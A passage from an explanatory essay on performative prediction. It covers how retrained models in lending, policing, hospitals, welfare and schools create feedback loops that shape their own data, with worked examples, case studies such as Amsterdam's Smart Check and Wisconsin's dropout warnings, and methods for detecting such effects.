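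Hardt concludes that retraining tends to find whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, even if that part is small. In his example, a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. If two videos have qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 and the first model swaps their scores, each retraining moves the scores a tenth of the remaining distance towards the true qualities, and the seventh puts the videos in the right order. Officers' discoveries in the urn model had no such independent part, which is why the influence of the starting counts never faded when crime rates were equal.

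A platform that needs only a ranking can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that if the positive feedback is equally strong for every item, this method recovers the ranking by quality from almost any starting point, however strong the feedback is.

### What the formula implies for bias

Hardt does not work out what his formula means for bias between groups, so the calculations below go beyond his paper.

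Bias in the starting model fades as long as retraining converges. Suppose a lender's first model puts a group's risk 10 points above the stable point, and there is no penalty. If *g* is 0.5, almost none of this error remains after ten rounds. If *g* is 0.9, about 3.5 points remain, so a lender that retrains once a year would still be overcharging the group a decade later.

Bias in *s* persists because every new batch of records contains it, and feedback magnifies it as in the first lending calculation. If the records add 2 points to *s* for one of two otherwise identical groups and *g* is 0.8, the gap between the predictions for the two groups settles at 10 points.

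A gap can also open when the records are accurate and the groups have the same *s*. High interest rates cause more defaults among people with little money to spare, so *g* may be larger for a poorer group. In this example, *g* is 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B.

| | *s* | *g* | Stable prediction, no penalty | Stable prediction, *d* = 1 | Actual default rate, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
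| Group A | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Group B | 10% | 0.8 | 50% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Without a penalty, the model rates group B as 2.5 times as risky as group A. It would pass an accuracy check, since 50% of group B do default. The penalty cuts the ratio to 1.25 and prevents many defaults, because both groups pay lower rates. But the lender now sets its rates assuming half as many defaults as actually occur, and may lose money.

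Unequal feedback can reverse a ranking. If *s* is 15% for group A and 10% for group B, but *g* is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the predictions settle at 21% for A and 25% for B, so the group with the lower risk apart from feedback ends up with the higher predicted risk. A penalty of *d* = 1 restores the order in this case, with predictions of 8.8% for A and 7.1% for B. Hardt acknowledges that when feedback varies, the stable predictions need not be proportional to the independent part of the outcome.

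A lender could measure the strength of the feedback from its own retraining history, and Hardt shows that three successive models are enough. Suppose a lender that uses no penalty predicts a 30% risk for some group, then 25%, then 22.5%. The second change is half the first, so *g* is 0.5. Then *s* is 25 − 0.5 × 30 = 10%, and the predictions will settle at 20%. Doing this separately for each group would let the lender distinguish the two causes of a gap between groups, unequal *s* and unequal *g*, but it would not show how much of *s* was recording error.

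The estimate divides one small change by another, so it needs a lot of data. It also fails if *s* or *g* changes between rounds, for example because a recession raises defaults. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the idea of stability to such cases, where the data change both because of the model and for outside reasons. In Hardt's version, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining if the feedback is always weak enough relative to the penalty, but the predictions may never settle, because they keep following the outside changes.

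### Stable models that fail one group

A stable model can also be much less accurate for one group than for another. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that could describe a college admissions test. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone whose natural score is at least 0.5 is qualified. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more qualified. Members of group A, who make up 70% of applicants, can add up to 20% of the pass mark, while members of group B can add only 1%.

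The college keeps moving the pass mark to maximise accuracy, and it settles at 0.625. Members of group A can add 0.125 to their scores, so exactly the qualified ones pass, and the model is 100% accurate for them. Members of group B can add only about 0.006, so those with natural scores between 0.5 and about 0.62 are qualified but fail. These are the model's only errors, and they make it 88% accurate for group B, with about 24% of the group's qualified members rejected. Retraining again would change nothing, because a lower pass mark would admit unqualified members of group A, which is larger.

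In another of their examples, which resembles the model by Hashimoto and colleagues, a service becomes stable only after one group of users has left.

Jin and colleagues show that adding a fairness rule to each round of retraining can stop the model from converging. This can happen with a common rule that penalises the difference between the groups' losses, and with standard versions of the method that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed, which gives extra weight to the people a model serves worst. Jin and colleagues designed alternative penalties and weights that reduce unfairness and still let the model converge.

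### Abrupt responses

Hospitals, schools and lenders often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. The 2020 theorem does not cover such systems. The hospital at the start of this section has no stable model, because any prediction above 40% leads to a death rate of 30%, and any other prediction leads to a death rate of 50%.

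Strong responses can make a stable model hard to find even when they are smooth. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that once *ρ* is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player has a reason to change alone. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any algorithm can find such an equilibrium efficiently in every large game. The result concerns the worst case for models with many parameters. Hardt's formula for a single prediction remains easy to solve.

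Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that using a larger penalty to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable models. The hospital example shows how a penalty can make a model stable but useless. With *d* = 1, the model predicts half the recorded death rate. When that rate is 50%, it predicts 25%, which is below the threshold, so doctors give no extra care and the death rate stays at 50%. Retraining then produces the same model, which never issues a warning.

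Another way round the problem, which Farina and Perdomo (2026) analyse in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, is to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each prediction. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that a stable mixture can always be found if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), however the data respond to the models.

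Their proof relies on learning algorithms that do nearly as well, over time, as the best single model chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model, so it also holds when the model affects the data. One such algorithm retrains on all past records, whereas the 2020 theorem covers retraining on only the latest batch.

If the hospital does this and gives every round equal weight, its predictions run 50%, 40%, 43.3%, 40%, 42%, 40% and so on. They settle near 40%, and doctors give extra care in every other round. This is stable in the new sense, because on average 40% of patients die and no other fixed prediction would fit the combined records better. But the predictions are off by about 10 percentage points in every round, and giving everyone the extra care would reduce the death rate to 30%. Choosing a model at random can also lead to different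 treatment for two identical patients.

Early versions of this approach required releasing too many models to be practical. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced the number of releases to roughly the number of parameters times log(1/error). For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about 10,000 under the earlier guarantee for general convex losses. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small. The number of releases grows with the number of parameters, so a model with thousands of parameters could still need more releases than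 the platform can make.

When *ρ* is at most 1, the decision-maker does not have to randomise among the models in the mixture this method finds, because averaging their parameters gives a single stable model.

### When refused applicants leave no data

The convergence results above assume that the records include outcomes for every kind of case, but a lender has no repayment records for the people it refuses. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how far wrong retraining can go without such records, using an example where applicants do not react to the model.

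Suppose every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten are renters, and the rest are homeowners. The model has a single weight, from zero to some maximum, which it adds to homeowners' scores and subtracts from renters' scores. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero. If the lender saw everyone's outcome, the best weight would be zero, and the lender would approve everybody.

But if the first model puts any positive weight on home ownership, the lender approves only homeowners. They all repay, so one round of retraining raises the weight to the largest value allowed, which fits the records best. Renters then get the lowest scores the model can give, although all of them would have repaid. Further retraining leaves the model unchanged, so it would pass a stability check that used only the lender's records.

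The proposed remedy uses accepted applicants to set limits on how likely similar refused applicants are to repay, then fits the model to a cautious estimate of the loss within those limits. If each round's update is off by at most *κ* as a result, the model eventually stays within about *κ*/(1 − *ρ*) of the true stable model. At *ρ* = 0.9, small errors in each round can therefore add up to about ten times their size.

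In a simulation of a lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method ended closer than any alternative to the model that full information would have produced. The alternatives included a model trained only on approved applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than that model, because the earlier rounds were missing the same people.

The limits depend on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people. A lender that uses a fixed cutoff cannot learn this from its records of accepted applicants. The main experiments assumed that the lender knew it, and in a further test the researchers estimated it from a few applicants approved at random. The lender therefore still needs to explore by approving some applicants it would otherwise reject.

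### Models trained on generated data

Models that produce labels, text or images can also affect their successors' training data, because their output can end up on the web, where developers collect much of that data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which are which. A model that always chooses the likelier label will call them all nurses. If people supply half of each round's new labels and the model supplies the rest, 83% of the new labels will be "nurse". A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it learned would keep the figure at two thirds.

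More generally, suppose each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* from the model, and training never adds more than *δ* to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never differs from the bias in the original human labels by more than

*δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

If 90% of new labels come from the model, the limit is ten times *δ*. In Hardt's formula, a feedback strength of 0.9 also multiplies a recording error by ten. The limit covers only the bias that the loop adds, so any prejudice in the human labels remains.

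Training on generated data can also make a model worse overall, a problem researchers call model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if developers train only on generated data. One reason is that rare things disappear by chance. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain phrase, and the next model learns from 1,000 generated sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A later model trained only on generated text is then unlikely to recover the phrase.

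In theory, adding real data in every round prevents model collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves this for models that estimate the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. Any fixed share of real data is enough, and the share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, although a smaller share slows learning.

Hardt reaches a similar conclusion for language models with unlimited data. If 10% of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, about 35% of an initial error remains after ten rounds. Keeping all the old data as well protects a model that was good to begin with, but it makes any initial error fade much more slowly, and halving the error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

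Experiments with mixes of real and generated data have given less consistent results. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a common type of image generator, cites some work in which a small share of generated data significantly reduced quality and other work in which real data prevented collapse. In practice, generators also introduce errors in each round. The study found that one of these errors, caused by cutting short a step of the mathematical process, is enough by itself to make the model drift away from the real data.

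## Why the behaviour is hard to foresee

A lender can use the retraining formulas to calculate where its predictions will end up only if it knows how borrowers respond to those predictions. It usually has to infer that response from its own records, and the response may also depend on other lenders' models and on the staff who use the predictions.

### Records that fit more than one future

Suppose a lender predicts that 20% of some group will default, sets its interest rates accordingly, and 20% do default. In Hardt's formula, this result is consistent with any feedback strength below 1. The table shows three possible strengths, and what would happen under each if the lender set the group's rates as though its default risk were 10%.

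| Feedback strength | Default rate apart from feedback | Default rate now | Default rate at the lower interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 20% | 12% |

The records look the same in all three cases, however many loans the lender makes. Hardt's method of estimating feedback strength from three successive models doesn't help, because it needs predictions that change, and this lender has already reached a stable point. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it.

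Two models can also fit past data equally well but perform differently once they are in use. Suppose two models are equally accurate on past loans, but one scores applicants by missed payments and the other by the number of credit lines they have open. Once applicants learn what counts, they can quickly close unused credit lines, but they can't erase a missed payment. The model that relies on credit lines then becomes less accurate, and records from before its launch could not have shown this.

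A small trial would supply some of the missing evidence, but its participants may respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. They also find that the more predictions change the world, the less one can learn from it.

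### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with a fixed dataset, training can produce many different models that do equally well on test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Suppose a hospital's records contain two blood tests, A and B, whose results have always matched. A model predicts risk as

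*w* × A + (1 − *w*) × B.

Every value of *w* gives the same predictions on these records, so the records cannot be used to tell which value is best. If the hospital changes laboratories and test B starts to read 20 points too low, a model with *w* = 0.9 will be off by 2 points and a model with *w* = 0.1 by 18. Which model the hospital gets may depend on chance, because a common training method starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step. Since the two tests always match in these records, each step changes both weights equally, and the random difference between them remains.

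An underspecified model may have a fault that another version lacks, although both used the same data and code. Other faults come from the data and appear in every version. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did help to predict the labels, so retraining on the same pictures would probably reproduce the fault.

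D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The versions scored similarly on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which check a model on particular groups, on altered inputs or under new conditions. The researchers found such differences in every application they examined, including some that affected fairness.

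Those experiments involved no feedback, but each retraining is another point at which chance can affect a system's behaviour. A new version could have the same test score but treat some group differently, and its decisions would then produce different records.

### Links that nobody recorded

A decision system may also depend on other systems without its developers knowing. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), drawing on their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call a feedback loop hidden when two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. If the reviews improve, visitors click on different products, and the product system learns from those clicks. The systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each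 other's trades.

Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its developers, so correcting one model can make another less accurate. Suppose a lender's risk score runs 10 points too high, and the debt-collection team has built a model that uses the score and has learned to subtract 10. When the lender corrects the score, the collection model's estimates become 10 points too low.

Sculley and colleagues sum up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which they apply to a model's inputs, its settings and the selection of its data. In the Baltimore simulation, for instance, the choice of which crimes to include reversed the direction in which patrols drifted. Feedback is harder to notice when it builds up slowly, as it may when developers rarely update a model.

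### Several models, one population

Systems that are stable on their own can become unstable when they operate together. Suppose borrowers have loans from several lenders, and each lender's interest rates push up defaults with a feedback strength of 0.3. Without feedback, 2% of borrowers would default. With one lender, predictions settle at 2/(1 − 0.3) = 2.9%. With three lenders that all retrain together, the combined strength is 0.9 and predictions settle at 20%. With four, the combined strength is 1.2 and predictions rise until they reach a ceiling, even though a lender that carefully measured its own feedback strength would still find 0.3.

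Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two settings where this could happen. Banks may compete for the same customers, or each may have its own customers who also watch what other banks do. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) models the general case, in which every decision-maker retrains at the same time on data that all their models shape.

Several models can also produce chaos, meaning behaviour that follows exact rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that long-range forecasts fail. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved this for a model that could describe hedge funds predicting a price. Each fund uses two indicators, with weight *x* on one and 1 − *x* on the other. The more the funds rely on an indicator, the more their trading pushes the price away from what it predicts. After each round, every fund shifts weight towards the indicator that would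 have reduced its error. If the funds all start with the same weights, one of the paper's simulations follows the rule

*x* (next round) = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) × e<sup>*α*(*x* − 0.7)</sup>),

where *α* = 20 × *η* × (1 + *L*). Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets how fast the funds adjust, and *L* is their combined influence on the price. A weight of 0.7 is the stable point.

Suppose *η* is 0.05 and each fund has an influence of 1. With eight funds that start at 0.2, the weight settles at 0.7. With nine funds, when the weight is close to 0.7, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the weight never settles there. With 14 funds, *α* is 15, and Piliouras and Yu found chaos. The table shows what happens from two nearly identical starting points under that rule.

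| Round | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.371 | 0.460 | 0.089 |
| 19 | 0.300 | 0.557 | 0.257 |

By round 19, one set of funds relies mainly on the second indicator and the other mainly on the first. The gap between them grows by about a third per round on average, so measuring the starting weight ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about eight rounds.

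Piliouras and Yu proved that the weights converge if the funds learn slowly enough relative to their combined influence. They also proved that if all the funds share a fixed learning rate, however low, enough additional influence leads to chaos. A fund with a low learning rate could therefore still end up in a chaotic market because competitors have joined. A single fund with enough influence can also produce chaos. In the simulations, the chaos persisted when the funds had only noisy data. These results cover one learning rule and one kind of response, and they do not show that real markets or lenders behave this way.

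### People who use the predictions

Staff decide how to act on many predictions, and their reactions are hard to anticipate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes the collaboration between people and models as a feedback loop of its own, because predictions influence people and the model then learns from their feedback.

In Kentucky, judges receive risk scores when they decide on bail. The economist Alex Albright found that they overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Testing the scores alone would not reveal this. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 people in each of two groups, but judges detain 10 of the first group and 20 of the second. The court then sees how 90 people in the first group behave after release, but only 80 in the second, so the next model has less data about the group that judges treated more harshly.

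People can also pick up a model's bias. In experiments published in 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained a model on slightly biased human judgements, such as whether a set of faces looked more sad than happy. The model exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with it became more biased themselves. If developers kept retraining a model on its users' judgements, the model always had twice the users' bias, and the users moved a tenth of the way towards it each round, their bias would grow by 10% per round and double in just over seven rounds. It would grow more slowly if new users with the original bias kept replacing existing ones.

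### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model shows how a careful test before launch can fail to predict what happens afterwards. In 2019, the city began designing the system, called Smart Check, to help it investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding errors in a larger share of the applications it did investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

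Amsterdam had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model that look different depending on the fairness measure.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
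| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose as its measure the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly.

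In the test on old applications, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had merited investigation. If each of those 60 counts as 0.8 of a record and each of the other 40 as 1.3, the rate in the training data falls from 60% to 48%.

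The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in testing. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and full-time parents became even more likely to be wrongly flagged relative to other applicants. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that balancing nationalities would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

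The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The table shows which groups each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| Process | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, old applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before launch | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women |

In live use, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also flagged too many people overall and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy.

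Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause for the reversal. Chance may explain part of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 137 women and 112 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier data, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted condition is more common. It also notes that the size and direction of such effects depend on the data, and that reweighting may correct harm when the labels miss true cases in a group.

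The live results matched the caseworkers' pattern, but that doesn't show the model copied the caseworkers. Sources disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old process, which left the city nothing to compare it with.

Smart Check was never retrained on its live results, so feedback through the training data cannot have caused the reversal. Amsterdam stopped the pilot after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy, though the project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias had prompted no comparable correction. Few cases are documented in even this much detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence about how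 public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

### Why accurate prediction is still possible

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible in principle, because people's reactions to a published forecast change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that these reactions alone do not rule out an accurate forecast.

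Suppose an app predicts what share of drivers will take a bridge, and drivers avoid it if the app predicts heavy traffic. If the app predicts a share *p*, the actual share is

*R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6 × *p*.

80% of drivers take the bridge when the prediction is 0%, and only 20% do when it is 100%. A prediction of 50% comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why a prediction that comes true must exist whenever *R* is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The outcome cannot be lower than a prediction of 0% or higher than a prediction of 100%, so prediction and outcome must be equal at some point in that range.

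This argument fails for a hospital that acts only above a threshold, and it gives no way to find the right forecast when *R* is unknown. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) addressed both problems by proving that a forecaster can always learn predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many chosen groups, even if the response has jumps. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

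One suitable algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those on similar people and similar predictions. If outcomes have been higher than its predictions even near the top of the scale, it predicts 100%. If outcomes have been lower than its predictions even near the bottom, it predicts 0%. Otherwise it searches for a prediction at which the weighted errors cancel out. The finished forecaster picks one of the algorithm's past versions at random for each case.

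The proof requires that predictions affect outcomes but not people's features, and that the response to a given prediction stays the same over time. The forecaster must also have the outcome of every case it learns from, but a lender has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refuses.

Perdomo also showed that such predictions can be nearly useless. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between predicting 50% and predicting slightly more is right on average, because the event happens half the time. But those predictions don't help identify which cases will have the event, and their average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. If the forecaster always predicted 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be only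 0.01. Always predicting 100% would give the same error, with the event happening 99% of the time. If the event is finishing school, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which nearly everyone finishes to the one under which almost no one does.

### Forecasting an outcome and foreseeing a course

These theorems answer Morgenstern's objection to public forecasts, but foreseeing how a decision system will develop over several years is a different task. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cannot change events because nobody acts on them. Even a researcher who simulates the next ten years of a lender's decisions and tells no one has to know how borrowers will respond, which version of the model the lender will train and what other lenders will do.

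Accuracy in each round also doesn't determine where a system ends up. In the hiring model described earlier, an employer can be right to expect that nobody in a group will qualify or that 80% will. In the urn model with equal crime rates, the eventual split of patrols is random, so even someone who knew every rule could not predict it.

Trying out models one after another may not show where the system will end up either. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, when feedback is strong enough, finding a single stable model can take exponentially many rounds of refitting in the worst case. Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by choosing among models at random, and their guarantee also holds when several learners share a population and when responses depend on every earlier model. But the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so it can't be used to predict what any particular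 version will do.

Under the hedge-fund rule, the long-run average weight is much easier to forecast than the weight in a particular later round. Each round changes the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the weight, by −15 × (*x* − 0.7). Since *x* never drifts all the way to 0 or 1, these changes must cancel out over time, so the average weight approaches 0.7 even though the path is chaotic. Someone who knew the rule could forecast that average very accurately. But in the first 19 rounds, the weight that started at 0.2 ranges from 0.30 to almost 1, and a forecaster with a slightly wrong starting value would soon be unable to predict the funds' next weight.

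## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

If a lender's recorded default rate rises from 5% to 7% in two years, the cause could be a recession or the lender's own interest rates. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes exogenous changes, which begin outside the model, from endogenous ones, which the model's use causes. An ageing population changes a hospital's data exogenously, while a triage model that alters which patients turn up changes it endogenously. Both kinds of change can look the same in the records. To tell them apart, an operator usually needs some cases that were affected by the outside change but not by the system.

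### Tracing the loops

The easiest check is to go through the data field by field and ask whether the system's decisions could have changed who appears in it, what their features are or which outcomes staff recorded. For example, a hospital might predict which patients will return soon after discharge and give the high-risk ones extra follow-up. The follow-up prevents some readmissions, which lowers the recorded risk. But patients who know about the extra care might exaggerate their symptoms to get it, which raises their predicted risk. These two loops have opposite effects, so the average could stay steady even when both are present.

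An operator can use tracing to identify what to measure, but not to determine how strong each loop is. Tracing also misses links nobody knows about, such as another team's use of the same score. It requires records of how each entry arose, such as whether police discovered a crime or a resident reported it.

### Logging the chance of each decision

An operator can also store each case's probability of receiving the decision it got. Suppose a welfare office scores 2,000 recipients, and 30% of the high-scoring half and 10% of the low-scoring half have broken a rule. The office investigates recipients at random within each half, and in the second year it changes the share of investigations drawn from each.

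| | Share investigated, high / low | Violations found, high / low | Rate among those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% / 40% | 180 / 40 | 22% |
| Year 2 | 90% / 10% | 270 / 10 | 28% |

The true violation rate was 20% in both years, and recorded violations rose only because the selection changed. Dividing each count by its logged probability, as in the patrol-data correction, gives 180/0.6 + 40/0.4 = 400 violations in year 1 and 270/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 400 in year 2.

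As with patrols, lopsided selection makes the estimate less precise. Finding 13 violations instead of 10 in the low-scoring half in year 2 would move the estimate to 21.5%. The method fails with a fixed threshold, because everyone below it had no chance of being selected. Staff who override the model cause a similar problem, because nobody knows how likely a caseworker was to select a given person on a hunch. Weighting corrects for who was selected, but not for any effect the decision had on them afterwards.

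### Keeping a random or untouched group

Checking a small random group can show whether a recorded rate is rising because people behave differently or because officials look harder. Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 10,000 people in the north and 10,000 in the south, and 10% of recipients in each district make a reporting error each year. The city's system sends more and more investigators north, so the share of errors they catch there rises from 20% to 40% to 60%, while it stays at 20% in the south. The city doesn't know these percentages, but every year it picks 500 recipients at random from each district and checks them all in the same way, whatever score the system gave them.

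| | Errors in ordinary records, north / south | Errors in the random check, north / south |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 / 200 | 52 / 49 |
| Year 2 | 400 / 200 | 47 / 53 |
| Year 3 | 600 / 200 | 51 / 50 |

By year 3, a model trained on the ordinary records would rate people in the north as three times as risky. If their behaviour had caused this, the random check should have found about 150 errors there, but it found 51. The count would usually fall between 37 and 63 if their behaviour had not changed, so the rise in rated risk must come from greater attention to the north.

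The checkers should not see the scores, because they may look harder at people the system rates as high risk. The city also has to keep these results apart from its other records, which Rotterdam failed to do. A sample of 500 people is enough to rule out a tripling of the rate, but not a gradual change. To detect a rise from 10% to 12% reliably, the city would need about 3,800 people in each sample.

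If the random check had found more errors, the city still would not know whether the system or something else had changed people's behaviour. To find out, it would need a comparison group whose cases staff handle without the system. A recession would affect both groups, while the system's effects should appear mainly in the group whose cases it handles. The comparison is less reliable if those effects also reach the comparison group, for example when borrowers warn their friends not to apply.

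### Comparing successive models

The stability check described earlier, which refits a model to the data its own use produced, also shows whether those data have changed, but not why. An untouched group can also help identify the cause. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers defaulted before it began to set interest rates by predicted risk, and it keeps a random group on the old rates. If a model refitted to the main group now predicts a 14% default rate and one refitted to the untouched group predicts 11%, about one percentage point of the rise came from outside causes and three from the lender's pricing.

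Two versions can also differ by chance, so the lender should train each several times from different random starting points and see how much the results vary. The larger weakness is that a biased system passes the check once it reaches a stable point, which is the echo chamber that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe.

### Simulating local conditions

A simulation can run the same city or loan book with and without the feedback loop, which isolates the effect of feedback exactly. It can also test a remedy without risk to anyone. But the result depends on how strongly people respond. In the lending formula, a recording error of 2 points grows to 2.5 points if the feedback strength is 0.2 and to 20 points if it is 0.9, so a lender that has to guess the strength learns very little. If the lender can use an untouched group to narrow the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast narrows to between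 2.9 and 4 points, which is precise enough to act on.

Using numbers from one city to simulate another is risky, because reporting habits and patrol effects differ between cities. I would trust a simulation more to show which assumptions matter than to predict how a system will eventually behave.

### Running a trial of the decision policy

Cluster-randomised trials, described earlier for hospitals, also work for offices and schools, and their results include the effect of staff reactions.

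Schools have tested early-warning systems, which predict which pupils are likely to drop out. *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation*, from the research organisation AIR, describes a trial involving 73 high schools in three Midwestern states and more than 35,000 pupils. The schools were randomly assigned to start using such a system in 2014/15 or wait a year. AIR reports that chronic absence and course failures both fell significantly within a year. A later review of the same trial is less positive, and mentions a small fall in chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grade averages.

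The delayed start meant that no school went without the system permanently. It also ended the comparison after a year, long before most of these pupils could graduate and before any effect on them could appear in the data used to retrain the model.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Researchers can sometimes use a cutoff in a system's own rules to estimate its effect when nobody has run a trial. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used more than 40 features to predict each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time. It labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk, and advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the labels helped.

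DEWS labelled pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5%. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, the comparison suggested earlier for lenders' cutoffs. They compared pupils within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff should reflect what the label led schools to do.

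| Change of label | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

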